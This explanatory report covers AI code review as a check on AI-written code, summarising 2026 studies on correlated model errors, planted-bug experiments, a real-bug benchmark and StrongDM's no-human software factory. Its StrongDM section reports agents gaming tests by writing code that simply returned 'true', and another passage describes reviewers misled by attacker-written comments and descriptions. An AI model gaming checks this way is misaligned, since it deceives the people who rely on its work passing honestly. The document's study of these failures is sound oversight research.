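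Models also share mistakes when they write code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 48 AI-written programs for the same specification on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a different model would also have to interpret. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that such votes give 43–44% of the benefit expected if failures were independent, and less than 30% when all the programs come from one model.

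Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than changing the model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested checks on agents' actions, such as changing a database's structure, when the data behind the decision might be out of date. A single model approved 75% of the unsafe actions. Requiring a different model that read the same data to agree lowered this only to 62.9%. A second check by the same model with an independent source lowered it to 33.3%, and one by a different model with an independent source lowered it to 22.9%. The models were tiny, and the effect of the source didn't reappear in a test on financial documents, so the numbers won't apply to code review. For code, the independent source would be the specification or the result of running the program.

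### Zietsman's three experiments

Zietsman tested the circularity argument in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. An AI reviewer read each function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran scenarios, which are short executable examples of the required behaviour, against the same functions, and the scenarios caught every bug.

The first experiment used five textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in code that splits a list into pages. Claude found all five in every run, which didn't support the hypothesis. Zietsman then tried code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade.

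In the second experiment, Claude caught three of the five bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four runs. Some of these bugs had visible signs in the code, such as a year fixed at 365 days. Claude never caught the fifth bug, which was in a function that estimates interest rates between known points. The function interpolated linearly, but the bond market's convention is log-linear interpolation, and nothing in the code suggested the error. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the function correct.

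(In an earlier version, the functions' comments stated the conventions. Zietsman had to remove them and start again, because a comment that states the rule is itself a specification.)

The third experiment compared Claude with OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. This is how often each caught the bug:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
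| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity billing | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The medical rule is that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis. All four reviewers missed it in all 20 runs. The fuel function had swapped the reserves for jets (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes). Claude described the swapped values as official in every run, while Gemini caught the swap every time. A different model can therefore catch an error that one model misses, but not if none of them has learned the rule. No model is likely to have learned a company's unpublished policy on who may read which records.

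Zietsman calls these results directional and admits several limits. The bugs were planted and chosen to test the hypothesis, and the scenarios were aimed at exactly those bugs, so the scenarios' perfect score is little evidence of how an ordinary specification would perform. Two of the four reviewers in the last experiment run on Anthropic models. Small accidents also affected the results. Gemini at first read the specification files from the disk, and Amazon Q's score on the gas-day bug fell from 5/5 to 2/5 when Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer. The experiments also didn't compare the same reviewers with and without the specification, which is the comparison a gate's designer would most want.

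### Models reviewing their own code

Models can often find flaws in their own code when asked to review it, so their reviewing mistakes don't completely coincide with their writing mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), five models wrote programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks, and a solver searched for inputs that would trigger a flaw. A typical program multiplied the number of items by their size without checking that the result fit in 32 bits, so it could reserve too little memory. Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 programs with solver-proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

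Six conventional analysis tools together caught only 2 of 90 such flaws. Telling the models in advance to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. A separate review therefore seems much more useful than a security reminder in the prompt.

The 79% needs some caution, though, because all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. The flaws were also mostly of a familiar kind, like those in Zietsman's first experiment. The models are now old, and Blain and Noiseux run the company behind the checker that found the flaws.

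A model may also appear to favour its own code, but *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that this is mostly a preference for documented code. When only one of two solutions had a descriptive comment, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when other models had written both. A reviewer with this preference can approve bad code because it is well commented.

### How many real bugs do review agents catch?

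Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on real bugs. A "lights-off" factory runs without people, and here the term means that AI both writes and reviews the code. The benchmark has 1,000 past changes from 98 GitHub repositories, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of the cases, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half it was found afterwards. The AI reviewer gets the change, its description and the repository as it was at the time, but isn't told that there is a bug. It succeeds if one of its top five comments identifies the bug.

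The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs at a cost of about $3 and ten minutes per change. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had slipped past them. People and the agent together would therefore catch

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% ≈ 82.1%

The 50% for people comes from how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure human skill, and the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody found. Still, people and the agent both miss 17.9%, not far above the 14% expected if their misses were independent, so a person and an AI seem to complement each other fairly well.

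Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two large private code bases, where detection dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% on GitHub. That difference explains about a fifth of the drop.

The agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed code, tests and settings. They also did worse on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked. They opened the faulty file in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%. The agents ran code in only 8% of their steps, although doing so helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that others missed.

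Some agents trusted a change's own comments and description. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because of claims in both a comment and the pull request's description that it worked as intended. An attacker can exploit this at a trust boundary, since whoever submits the change also writes the description. A gate could run one review with the comments and description removed, but nobody seems to have tested this.

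More reviewers helped only a little. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the bugs alone and 60.8% when an agent merged three of its reviews. A panel of three different models caught 59.8%, so mixing models gave no advantage here, unlike in Song's experiment. One possible reason is that the merging step discarded findings that only one reviewer had made. Both the merged reviews and the panel cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a longer list of findings, ranked by severity, raised the share caught to 62.7% for about the same money.

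Yang and colleagues recommend lights-off operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences, with a person making the final decision on anything more serious. They advise putting more human effort into large and mixed changes, splitting up unrelated ones, and giving the agent written project knowledge. They also recommend that people remain responsible for long-term maintainability, which people judged better than the agents did. Zietsman suggests almost the opposite, that AI review should concentrate on the structure of the code base, for instance by spotting a half-finished move from one design to another. No controlled study has tested that idea, and the benchmark's results count against it.

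Every change in the benchmark contains a known bug, so the results don't show how often an agent would object to a sound change. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and a gate that rejected a change for any comment might accept almost nothing. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models requirements in prose and compared their verdicts on correct and faulty code. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

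### StrongDM: no human writes or reads the code

StrongDM sells software that controls who may access which systems, which puts much of its code at a trust boundary. In July 2025 it set up a team of three to build software without writing any code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's rules. People must neither write nor review code, and a team that spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has "room for improvement".

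The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents cheated, for example by writing code that simply returned "true". The team then replaced the tests with scenarios, descriptions of how a customer would use the product from start to finish. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the code base, where the coding agents can't rewrite them or fit the code to them.

To run the scenarios, the team used coding agents to build working copies of outside services such as Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from the services' public documentation and that the copies were meant to work with existing client software for the real services. Simulated users can then go through thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' limits.

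A language model judges the runs. The team then measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user, instead of recording a pass or a fail. This makes some sense for software that contains AI and may behave differently each time.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the builder and the judge may share blind spots, and that agents will learn to score well on the measure instead of serving the user. It also asks who is liable if a security product fails because of code that no human has read, and what the company should tell its customers. The company's standard contract terms contain nothing about how the software was written or checked.

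For a trust boundary, the average is the bigger problem. Honest users never send leftover bytes, so the tolerant echo server would satisfy all of them and score 100%. Even code that scores 99.9% would be unsafe if the remaining 0.1% of runs let a stranger in. The copies have a similar weakness. If an agent misreads Okta's documentation in the same way when building both the copy and the product, the two will work together despite the mistake. Testing the copy with Okta's own client software should catch some of these mistakes.

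McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents, and StrongDM doesn't appear to have published any since. The practice shows that a small team can work this way, but there is no evidence yet on how secure the product is. Willison, who saw a demonstration in October 2025, was impressed by the copied services but surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. He also doubted that many teams could justify spending $20,000 a month per engineer.

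### Which escalated changes can an AI reviewer take?

We can use the benchmark's detection rate in the gate's cost rule. In the example for that rule, 20 of the 780 submissions that passed the checks (2.6%) were defective. If an AI reviewer catches 64.2% of those 20 and raises no false alarms, about 7 of the remaining 767 submissions (0.9%) are defective. With a loss of 100,000 per defect, the threshold for accepting is 0.4%, so the gate should still escalate to a human.

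When the possible loss is smaller, the AI review can determine whether the gate should accept a submission. The review raises the limit on the loss from a defect, below which the gate should accept these submissions, from about 16,000 to about 43,000. The higher limit is probably optimistic, since defects that have already passed the tests may be harder to find, and private code is harder to review than public code.

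An AI reviewer is most useful when a machine can check its answer. If the prover fails on a proof obligation, the AI can look for the missing loop invariant or for an input that makes the code fail. The prover then checks the invariant, or the gate runs the code on the input. It doesn't matter whether the reviewer shares the author's blind spots, because the gate acts on the result of the check, not on the reviewer's opinion. If the reviewer finds nothing, the change goes to a human as before.

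| Escalated change | What the AI reviewer does | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved obligation or timeout | Looks for a proof step or a failing input | The prover or a test run |
| Small, self-contained change with a modest possible loss | Compares the code with the specification | The AI reviewer |
| Boundary code that no specification covers | Reads it first and proposes inputs that might break it | A person |
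| Changed specification | Finds an example that the old and new versions treat differently | The specification's owner |

A specification's owner should still review any change to it, even though AI judges caught most of the faulty textbook contracts in the *claimcheck* tests. Only the owner knows whether the server should refuse 00 02 "hello", and the diagnosis codes show what happens when a reviewer has to guess a rule. In projects that follow SLSA's two-person rule, an AI's approval doesn't count for any change.

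Before letting an AI reviewer make any decisions, a team can test it with planted defects, as it would a human reviewer. At about $3 per review, testing it on 100 defects costs $300 and takes a day or so, compared with five months for the human team in the earlier example. The defects should come from the team's own private history, since the model may have seen public ones in training. The test should also include sound changes, to count false alarms. The team would have to repeat the test with every new model, because Yang and colleagues found that some upgraded models caught more bugs overall but missed some that the older model had found.
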